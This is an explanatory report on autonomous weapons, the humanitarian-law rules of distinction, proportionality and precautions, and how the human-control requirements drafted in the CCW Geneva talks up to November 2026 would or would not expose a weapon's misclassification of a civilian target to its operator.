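# Whether human control requirements protect civilians from autonomous weapons

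## Autonomous weapons, the rules that protect civilians, and the talks in Geneva

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without a human carrying out those tasks. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss what limits such weapons need. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of the argument is about human control, meaning what a person must know and decide before a machine attacks and what that person must still be able to stop afterwards. In November 2026, the treaty's parties gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument but did not settle whether it will be legally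 binding.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on which tasks a human still performs after activation, not on the weapon's shape or the sophistication of its software. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE) conducts the Geneva talks. In its Chair's working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), states provisionally characterised an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, uses a shorter definition that omits "identify". The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that the user will probably not know who or what the weapon will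 strike, or when or where, which is the consequence that worries the ICRC most.

Someone launches an autonomous weapon or switches it on. Software then compares readings from its sensors (cameras, radar, heat detectors) with a target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target. If they match, the weapon fires. No operator has to review or approve that step, as Human Rights Watch noted in the news release *UN* (2025). The person therefore decides to attack a type of target within an area and a period of time, and the weapon determines which particular object or person to strike, and when.

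Most military drones work differently. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper flies it over a satellite link, watches the video and releases the missile. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets to people, who then decide whether to attack and may use any weapon they have. Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by the Guardian. As long as an officer decides on each strike, even very quickly, this software is not an autonomous weapon. The boundary is clearer in law than in practice, because an officer who approves a proposal with no other evidence has not examined the target either.

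A weapon can also be autonomous without machine learning. In its automatic setting, the Phalanx gun on warships detects an incoming missile by radar, checks its speed and course against fixed criteria and shoots, because no sailor could react in time. Mines are even simpler. It is debatable whether a pressure fuze "identifies" anything in the Geneva sense, but the danger to civilians is familiar, because the target profile is a weight on the ground and a farmer's foot matches it as well as a soldier's. Depending on its design and use, AI may add behaviour that people find harder to predict or explain, as the Turkish outlet A News pointed out in an explainer on the November conference.

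Officers and engineers often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has approved that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, either nobody supervises the attack after activation or a supervisor could not stop it. Under the Geneva characterisation, only the second and third kinds are autonomous. These labels are rough, because one system may offer several settings and a supervisor on the loop who has two seconds to react is much less able to intervene than one who has ten minutes.

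States have also disagreed for a decade over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States want to keep it because it is in the Group of Experts' mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others would drop it, arguing partly that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality. They have a point where civilians are concerned, because a system built to destroy radar stations can also kill people living nearby, and a system that only maims needs control just as much.

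The current extent of the use of such weapons is harder to establish than the public debate suggests. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters in August 2026 that armies already use them on the battlefield and in a broader range of environments than before. The same Al-Monitor (2026) report cites experts who know of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon directly targeted humans. These statements can both be true, because a weapon that autonomously attacks vehicles or radars does not target people as such. Public information also often does not show how much a human was involved in a given strike.

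### The three rules and the judgements behind them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. Its main text on attacks is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined that protocol, but the three rules that matter most here are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

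The first rule, distinction, allows attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Someone therefore has to judge what a person is doing, not just what they look like or carry. An object becomes a military objective if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers an advantage at the time, so a school may be a military objective one day and not the next. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are.

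Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not attack even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to estimate who will be near the target, decide what the target is worth to the operation, and weigh the harm against the advantage without a formula or a common unit. The legal test is what the commander could reasonably expect from the information available at the time, not how the attack turned out.

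The rule of precautions adds duties to those two judgements. Before an attack, those who plan it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. During the attack, they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

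A soldier who aims a rifle does much of this in one moment and about one target. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search a stretch of road for armoured vehicles for an hour has to judge distinction in advance, by asking whether anything civilian on that road could match the target profile. He also has to judge proportionality without knowing which vehicle the weapon will pick or who will be standing beside it. The duty to suspend the attack depends on a problem becoming apparent to a human. If the weapon misidentifies a tractor as a tank and its operator sees only the word "tank", that duty may never arise. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office doubted that machines can make the complex assessments that IHL requires, according to A News. The example raises a more awkward difficulty, because a human makes every assessment in it and still gets it wrong.

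### From the first expert meetings to the report of September 2026

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013, when they told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, the parties created the Group of Experts, which is open to all of them and began work in 2017.

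The treaty's consensus rule has shaped the talks ever since. Any one of the parties, now 128, can block a decision, so the most reluctant military powers can veto any line of a text. But any text the parties do agree on has the assent of states that build the weapons, which a treaty made only by willing states would lack.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* summarises them as holding that international law takes precedence over every weapons system and that humans are always responsible for its use. A push to negotiate binding rules failed two years later at the Sixth Review Conference. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia. China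 said it did not object to binding measures if states first agreed on definitions.

In November 2023, the parties gave the Group of Experts a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between. The coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the Group would go on gathering ideas, with ten meeting days a year and no duty to negotiate. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had jointly called for a legal instrument by 2026.

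Supporters of a treaty meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, though its resolutions do not bind the states that build the weapons. On 2 December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions; Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution led to a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended, Human Rights Watch reported. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in support of a further resolution in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, voted to call for negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* names the five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and counts China, Iran and Saudi Arabia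 among the abstainers. The majority had held, but the United States and Israel, which had not opposed the 2024 resolution, now voted against. Some of the shift is explained by the difference between the texts, because a meeting is easier to accept than a call to negotiate.

The Group of Experts in Geneva finished its work on the night of 4 September 2026 and adopted a report by consensus. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, states had agreed on a characterisation of autonomous weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk and ensure accountability.

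Reaching consensus weakened the text. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent some 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the result "significantly watered down". In August the ICRC had judged the elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument, but it was assessing the draft before those changes, so its judgment is weaker support for the report.

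### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to decide what to do with the experts' elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The campaign groups Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year negotiating mandate in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

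Around 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The positions of the other military powers are less clear. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's article relaying the Guardian's account. But the same article lists European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some delegations may have preferred a non-binding agreement but been willing to accept a treaty.

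Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. For much of the week, states met informally behind closed doors. A draft that AFP saw near the end would have launched negotiations on a framework protocol setting out how existing international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules where appropriate. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that others shared the blame. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, Head Topics' version of the report, quotes him as insisting that "nobody's innocent".

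The talks ended before dawn on Saturday, 21 November. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Group of Experts will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol. The nature of the instrument is as undecided as it was in 2023.

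Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. She conceded that Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, as A News reported, and urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, said that states had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year.

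Nakamitsu's reading has some support. The new mandate is for the instrument itself rather than elements of one, and a UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention did produce a treaty in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could take decisions by vote. In Geneva, the state that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also refuse the word "binding" in 2028. Until then, soldiers have the duties that IHL already gives them, and governments do not have to obey the elements on human control that they have agreed on.

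Whether a binding protocol would make civilians safer depends on what the human control requirements oblige the commander who sets an autonomous weapon's limits and the operator who supervises it to do. It also depends on whether those requirements still work when the weapon has mistaken a civilian for a target and nothing the operator can see reveals the mistake.

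## What the Geneva texts require of human control

Most of the control requirements that diplomats drafted in Geneva apply to states. A state should test an autonomous weapon, limit what it can do, train the people who use it and keep it under a chain of command. The texts mention commanders and operators mainly as people the state has to instruct, equip and hold to account. Their own duties during an attack come from the three rules of IHL, which the texts repeat and in a few places make more specific.

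### Drafts, verbs and legal force

The Chair of the Group of Experts, Robert in den Bosch, revised his rolling text many times. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version of 26 November 2024 and revisions in March, May and September 2025. The version of 18 December 2025 is a good place to start because it contains wording the Group had provisionally agreed on, with the understanding that nothing was final until the whole text was agreed. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the later documents: another rolling text on 5 June 2026, a draft final report on 7 July, a revised draft on 3 September and the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3).

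Two accounts describe the final report's paragraphs on control, but neither quotes them. One is the Chair's presentation to states, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, and the other is Human Rights Watch's assessment. The comparison with the final elements therefore relies on these descriptions and on transcripts of the last days of drafting, not on the official wording.

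None of the versions is legally binding. In the drafts, "it is prohibited" and "must" generally mark existing legal rules. The American delegation said on 3 September that it had accepted "must" only in sentences that reflect a current legal obligation, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Should" marks a measure that a state may decline to take without breaking a rule. Russia wanted to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in the paragraph on guidance and training, but Ireland objected that "should" was already quite weak.

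Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that every "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. She added that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct human control. Other states hope to build more on the text, but Turkey's reading is hard to fault as a description of its current legal force, because a "must" in a non-binding document creates no duty for a state that does not already have one.

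Under the December text, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch deleted that paragraph on 3 September because of its verb. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he told delegates that some of them could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have.

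### Effects that nobody can anticipate or limit

The strictest control requirement is in paragraph 2 of the third part of the GGE on LAWS's December text, which delegates call Box III. It bans the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate its effects in the attack and limit them as far as IHL requires in that situation. Whoever decides on the attack must apply this test before launch, because afterwards the weapon chooses its targets alone. The result depends on the place as well as the weapon. A munition that homes in on radar signals may pass the test over open sea and fail it near a port, where civilian ships also use radar.

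The ban deals better with known errors than with hidden ones. Suppose trials have shown that a weapon mistakes one farm tractor in fifty for an armoured vehicle. The commander can then anticipate that farmers may be killed, and he must limit that risk or choose another weapon. If the trials included no tractors, he may anticipate the weapon's effects in good faith and get them wrong. The paragraph does not require him to look for errors that the tests could not reveal, although he still has the ordinary duty to take precautions.

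The United States opposed the paragraph. Its delegation called the language unclear and said it duplicated another paragraph, but said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects (United Nations transcript, 2 September). The ICRC defended the paragraph in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as a practical expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Both assume that the law already forbids a commander to launch a weapon without any idea of what it will hit, but they disagree on whether autonomous weapons need a separate prohibition on doing so.

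### Human judgement and control

Paragraph 6 of Box III contains the general requirement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL. It does not specify who must exercise this control or when. The term "context-appropriate" allows for the difference between a warship's crew defending itself over empty water and a patrol in a crowded town, but it sets no minimum for how long a person must have to decide or how much information they must have about the target.

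The Chair introduced his changes to the text at an online consultation for observers in late January 2026 (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asked for a stronger rule that would explicitly ban systems that inherently lack human control. Such a ban would make a weapon that left no room for human judgement unlawful wherever it was used, whereas a state can still argue under paragraph 6 that the context called for very little human judgement.

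*Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That wording would have offered little protection against misclassification, because an operator misled by a false label can easily show good faith. By September the drafts used "control and human judgement", and a representative of Nottingham University asked states to restore "human" before "control". Stop Killer Robots still read the revised draft as recognising that people exercise control, but the new wording makes it easier to argue that limits in the weapon's software also count as control.

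### Five measures for exercising control

Paragraph 7 lists five measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. The list is not exhaustive, and a state could claim to ensure them in other ways.

Measure 7A concerns the chain of command. It includes a legal assessment by a person, who should look especially at the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and it calls for due regard for ethical considerations. The person assesses what these functions will do rather than each object they pick out, so one assessment before launch could cover fifty strikes. In September, states reportedly deleted a duty to check each AI-identified target. The December text did not contain that duty, and 7A is the closest provision to it.

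Under 7B, those responsible for the weapon's use should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. They would do this by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. These limits are set before launch and reduce how many civilians can be exposed to a faulty classifier, but they do not correct the classifier.

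Measure 7C is meant to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the attack. If a commander authorises it to operate for half an hour over one valley, it should not be able to extend that to an hour or move to the next valley. A misclassification would not breach this limit, because software that identifies a tractor as a tank still registers the attack as within its parameters. In September the Chair began using "material" for such changes because he considered terms such as "substantially" too ambiguous. Turkey recorded its understanding that the weapon could still navigate and protect itself autonomously within the parameters a human had authorised.

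Under 7D, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer that destroys the munition after forty minutes satisfies the measure even if the operator cannot abort a strike in the tenth minute. Even where the state installs an abort control, the operator needs a reason to use it.

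Measure 7E of the December text would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects", to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians. The ICRC states in its working paper that previous versions of the rolling text restricted these weapons to "military objectives by nature", and cites 7E and a paragraph of the May 2025 text as examples, but 7E uses the looser phrase "military objects". An object is a military objective by nature if it is military regardless of how it is being used, like a tank or a warship. A civilian bus becomes a military objective only by use, when it carries troops, and the ICRC points out that it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. IHL does not define "military objects", and a state could argue that the term covers the bus.

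By July 2026, the text no longer included the restriction in either form. The ICRC asked states to restore the stricter wording and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Neither the Chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's account indicates that they did.

### Before deployment and at the screen

Box IV of the December text covers how states should manage a weapon before and between attacks. It opens by saying that states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for deleting those words because they imply that the measures are not legal obligations, and the campaign wants the whole text to become binding law.

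Two of the measures concern legal review. Before a state adopts a weapon, its lawyers should determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. They should review it again if a modification significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The second review matters for misclassification because a software update can change what the weapon takes for a target without changing its casing or warhead. In September the United States said it could not accept the paragraph on modifications as drafted, and Russia called it redundant. Brazil considered it absolutely central and suggested building on earlier American wording. The transcripts do not show which position prevailed.

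States should also use testing, training and instructions to ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects are understood. The December text includes realistic simulations of use in operational environments. In den Bosch explained on 2 September that he had adjusted the testing language over time to refer to simulations, so that no battleground would become a testing ground. That restriction is sensible, but a simulation can expose only errors involving things its designers thought to include.

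Box IV then calls for measures against unintended bias, including in data sets, and against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of output, despite other available evidence to the contrary. Both paragraphs qualify the duty with "as much as possible". Late in the talks, the United States and Britain agreed that neither paragraph needed a qualifier because "should" already kept them from being absolute.

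Part V deals most directly with what the operator sees. To reduce the risk of unintended engagements, states should provide understandable human-machine interfaces, guidance for personnel, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. "Understandable" is a modest standard. A display with a red box and the word "tank" is understandable, but it doesn't help the operator if the object is a tractor. The measure does not mention the system's degree of certainty, the alternative classifications or the original camera image, so a state could omit all three and still say that its interface met the description.

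### The responsible chain of human command and control

Part V also contains a firmer clause, under which states "must" ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The phrase goes back to the guiding principles of 2019. In Part V of the December text, the chain of command is a means of ensuring accountability. Measure 7A uses a similar phrase, without "human", but treats the chain of command as a way of exercising control. An arrangement for establishing who is accountable for a weapon therefore also counts as evidence that someone controls it.

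A chain of command offers some protection. It determines who may authorise the weapon, who receives the orders and who can cancel them. A platoon cannot release an autonomous weapon on its own if only the brigade commander may approve its use. The chain can also pass a decision to someone who knows more, such as a staff officer who has heard that displaced families are using the road.

A responsible chain of human command does not guarantee that anyone in it has looked at the object the weapon is about to hit. For example, a brigade commander could approve an hour's search for armoured vehicles, a staff officer could draw the area on the map, and an operator could launch the weapon, which destroys a tractor forty minutes later. Everyone would have acted within their orders, and every order could be traced to a responsible person. But the only data on the tractor would have been in the weapon's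 software, which had labelled it an "armoured vehicle". A more senior officer in the chain would have seen the same label unless he had another source.

In August the Chair suggested adding "in" before "control" in the clause on training, so that it would cover people who control the weapon but may not belong to the broader chain of command. The change seems to recognise this gap between commanders and operators. The Nottingham representative pointed out that the draft of 3 September omitted "human" before "chain of command" in the control measures but kept it in the paragraph on accountability. United Nations records show that Greece wanted human judgement and control under a "human chain of command and control". Since military chains of command consist of people anyway, the omission of "human" probably matters less than the lack of a duty to look.

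### From the July draft to the final elements

The draft of 7 July 2026 kept most of this structure, with its substantive part in paragraphs 25 to 46. According to the ICRC's working paper, paragraphs 31 to 34 contained prohibitions, including the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, and paragraph 36 required human judgement and control, with four practical measures. Paragraphs 38 and 39 covered the weapon's life cycle, including testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC urged states to keep the level of detail in paragraph 36, and Human Rights Watch (2026) named the same paragraph among the key elements to keep.

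On 3 September the words "as feasible" appeared in the new paragraph 36. Sri Lanka's delegate objected that they turned a legal duty into an operational preference and might excuse unmonitored attacks in very intense fighting. Her concern has some basis, because human checks are hardest to carry out when many targets appear at once. However, IHL already limits the duty of precaution to what is feasible. Stop Killer Robots was more worried that states could now treat the measures as optional instead of as a baseline. The Chair took these paragraphs into informal talks that evening, which the formal transcripts do not cover.

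The control measures were in paragraph 37 one day, but Turkey's statement the next day placed the rule on mission parameters in paragraph 36(d). One earlier paragraph had therefore been removed or merged with another. It may have been the ban on uncontrollable effects, which the American delegation had called a duplicate, but the new numbering alone does not prove that states removed it. The Chair's presentation mentions "related prohibitions" without listing them.

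The Chair also put on record which weapons the text was meant to cover. A weapon that itself selects targets from a category or class, such as all armoured vehicles in an area, remains within the characterisation of an autonomous weapon. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. This distinction implies that a weapon sent against such a formation could fall outside the characterisation, and so outside the control requirements, even though it might mistake a nearby civilian vehicle for part of the formation.

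According to Human Rights Watch, the last changes removed the references to design and development and the reference to ethical considerations. Brazil had argued for keeping a paragraph on design because that phase lays the groundwork for complying with all the other measures. If a weapon is designed to send back only a target label, training cannot later supply the information its operator is missing. States also shortened the paragraph on incidents. Under the December text, they "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The draft of 3 September no longer named these three tasks, and Britain's delegate remarked that the sentence now seemed to lack an object.

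The two accounts of the final report differ on which law human control must uphold. Human Rights Watch writes that states narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL only, while the Chair described control and human judgement as necessary "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". The Chair's phrase is more likely to follow the official wording, because he was presenting the document to the states that had adopted it and the same phrase appears in the 3 September draft. Many lawyers use the phrase to mean IHL, which would make Human Rights Watch's summary fair, but it can also include other rules that apply during a war, notably parts of human rights law. Either way, the final wording is narrower than December's "international law, in particular IHL", and would place fewer limits on a state that uses these weapons in policing.

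### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The requirement that might have most helped an operator facing a wrong classification was added and removed twice. An earlier rolling text required states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch quoted the sentence in January 2026 because the December text no longer contained it. The December text kept 7B, under which users should be able to anticipate and control the effects. By July the four terms had returned in paragraph 39(c), where, according to the ICRC, they applied to the weapon's operation and functioning. This was potentially an improvement, because an explanation of how a weapon functions can include why it selected a target, while an explanation of its effects may cover only the explosion.

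Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest defence of the four terms on 2 September. The delegate argued that commanders need predictability because they can judge whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate what the system will do. They need reliability because that judgement means something only if the system consistently behaves as anticipated. Investigators need traceability and explainability to find out afterwards what happened and who was responsible. The next day, Nottingham University's representative defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding them under foreseeable conditions of use.

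In the tractor case, a commander with a predictable weapon would have known before launch how it reacts to farm machinery. Traceability would have given investigators a record of what the sensors had measured. Of the four, only explainability could have informed the operator during the attack, if the system had shown him which features led it to label the tractor a "tank". No known version of the text required the system to show him this in time to act. He would also have needed some way to recognise that the explanation was wrong.

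Among the opponents, Russia said that nobody had made clear what the terms meant or how to apply them in practice, and offered to work on definitions. Israel saw no clear standard in them, especially in "traceable", and no clear link to compliance with IHL. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Australia had already proposed an answer to this point in the United Nations transcript of 2 September: a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The complaint about vagueness was fair, but definitions were available, and Pakistan, which wanted to keep predictability and traceability, said it was open to considering qualifiers.

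On 3 September, in den Bosch proposed a compromise that dropped "explainable" and kept the other three terms. Chile, Peru and several other delegations regretted the loss. The United States said it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph, and Israel agreed. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL, or assess collateral damage, without being able to predict the system's effects. According to Human Rights Watch, all four terms were gone by the time states adopted the report. The Chair's presentation a week later contains none of them, which is consistent with that account.

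In den Bosch did mention a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The word "can" dates from his draft of 3 September. The earlier December text called for states to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch explained that this is difficult to ensure, and that the new text would instead ensure that understanding is possible. He had a point, because no government can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon. But the weaker wording lets a state rely on a thorough manual that the operator on duty has never opened. Even an operator who knows the manual by heart learns from it only how the weapon behaves in general. He may know that it makes more mistakes in dust, for instance, but not that the vehicle now on his screen is one of those mistakes.

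### Which requirements would reveal a misclassification

The table below takes its wording from the December 2025 text, except for the row on paragraph 39(c), which uses the July 2026 draft. "No" in the last column means that a state could fully meet the requirement even if the operator saw only the weapon's own label for the target.

| Requirement | Force | When it acts | Must anyone show the operator a possible misclassification? |
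|---|---|---|---|
| No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects (III, 2) | Prohibition | Before launch | No |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (III, 6) | "Is needed" | Not specified | No |
| Responsible chain of command and a human legal assessment (7A) | Should | Mainly before launch | No |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements (7B) | Should | Before launch; the limits hold during the attack | No |
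| No significant change to mission parameters without a human (7C) | Should | During the attack | No |
| Timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct or similar mechanism (7D) | Should | During the attack | No |
| Defined perimeter and use only against "military objects" (7E) | Should | Before launch; the limits hold during the attack | No |
| Legal review of new and modified weapons (IV, 1–2) | Should; "must" for legal reviews in the September drafts | Before launch | No |
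| Testing, training and instructions (IV, 4) | Should | Before launch | No, though training can cover typical errors |
| Measures against data bias and automation bias (IV, 5–6) | Should | Before launch, with effects during the attack | No, though a state may choose to add warnings |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July 2026, 39(c)) | Should; absent from the final elements, according to Human Rights Watch | Before launch and afterwards; explanations could also help during the attack | No, though explainability came closest |
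| Understandable human-machine interfaces (V, 3A) | Should | During the attack | No |
| Individual accountability within a chain of human command and control (V, 2) | Must | Mainly afterwards | No |
| Internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents (V, 5) | Must | Afterwards | No |

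## Control over the weapon or control over its effects

A state could follow every control measure in the Geneva drafts and still give its operator only the weapon's own label to look at. Whether that weapon would be under human control depends on what "control" means, and delegates were still arguing about this in the last week of talks. Some think a person must be able to act on the weapon while it operates. Others think it is enough that someone can foresee and limit what the weapon does in a given attack. Several military powers also count as control the judgement people exercise when they design a weapon, plan its mission and activate it.

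Two examples help compare these readings. A missile-defence battery guarding a port has perhaps ten seconds after detecting an incoming missile before it is too late to fire. A loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds something to attack, spends up to an hour searching ten kilometres of road for armoured vehicles. If the battery's software mistook a light civilian aircraft for a cruise missile, or the munition's software mistook a tractor for a tank, the operator could not have seen the mistake in either case.

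Much of the evidence for states' positions comes from transcripts that the UN makes by automatic speech recognition and does not treat as official records. These transcripts are more reliable for the gist of a position than for its exact wording. In the transcript of the main debate on control, for example, Pakistan cites the African Group as saying that judgement "informs" control, while Japan cites the same statement as saying that judgement "involves" control. A delegation's written statement is more reliable, if one exists.

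### A person who can still act on the weapon

Ireland proposed that people should make the judgements IHL requires and remain able to act on them "throughout the operation of the system", as Singapore and Finland quoted it. Pakistan, which supported the proposal, said the text also made clear that this does not imply constant direct control.

Singapore's delegate thought that the text implied constant human control. She argued that such control contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, and wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate pointed out that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can still call off the attack later than a human could.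 That helps if the software detects its mistake, but a munition that still classifies a tractor as a tank will go on to attack it.

Norway's delegate answered Singapore well, saying that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, a person must be able to apply the outcome to the system at that moment. The battery's crew makes its main judgement when it switches to automatic fire. It must be able to switch back when the port reopens to civilian flights, but nobody has to intervene during the ten seconds. With the munition, a commander who learns after twenty minutes that displaced families have started using the road has to make a new judgement, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires him to reassess as circumstances change. On Norway's reading, he must then be able to recall the munition or confine it to another stretch of road.

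Singapore's objection is stronger against Sri Lanka, which wanted real-time control and called the word "indirect" a legal loophole. The objection also relies on air defence, an example that favours Singapore because people have almost no time to act. They would have plenty of time with a munition that circles for an hour, provided that the radio link works.

The United States acknowledged the concern that a long time may pass between a human's judgement and the weapon's effects. It suggested that people should be able to monitor the weapon and cancel or redirect an attack, but only "to the extent feasible". This qualifier has a basis in the law on precautions, but it does not specify when feasibility should be judged. For example, a state that builds a munition without a radio receiver could later claim, truthfully, that nobody could feasibly have recalled it.

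Even on Norway's reading, the commander needs a reason to recall the munition. He recalls it when somebody has told him about the families. Nobody has told him about the tractor, so although he can act on his judgement, he believes the munition has found a tank. Nigeria's delegate came closer to addressing this problem when he asked that control, direct or indirect, be sufficient to enable informed human judgement. An operator who knows only the label knows very little about the target, though Nigeria did not specify what else he should know.

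### Control over effects in a given attack

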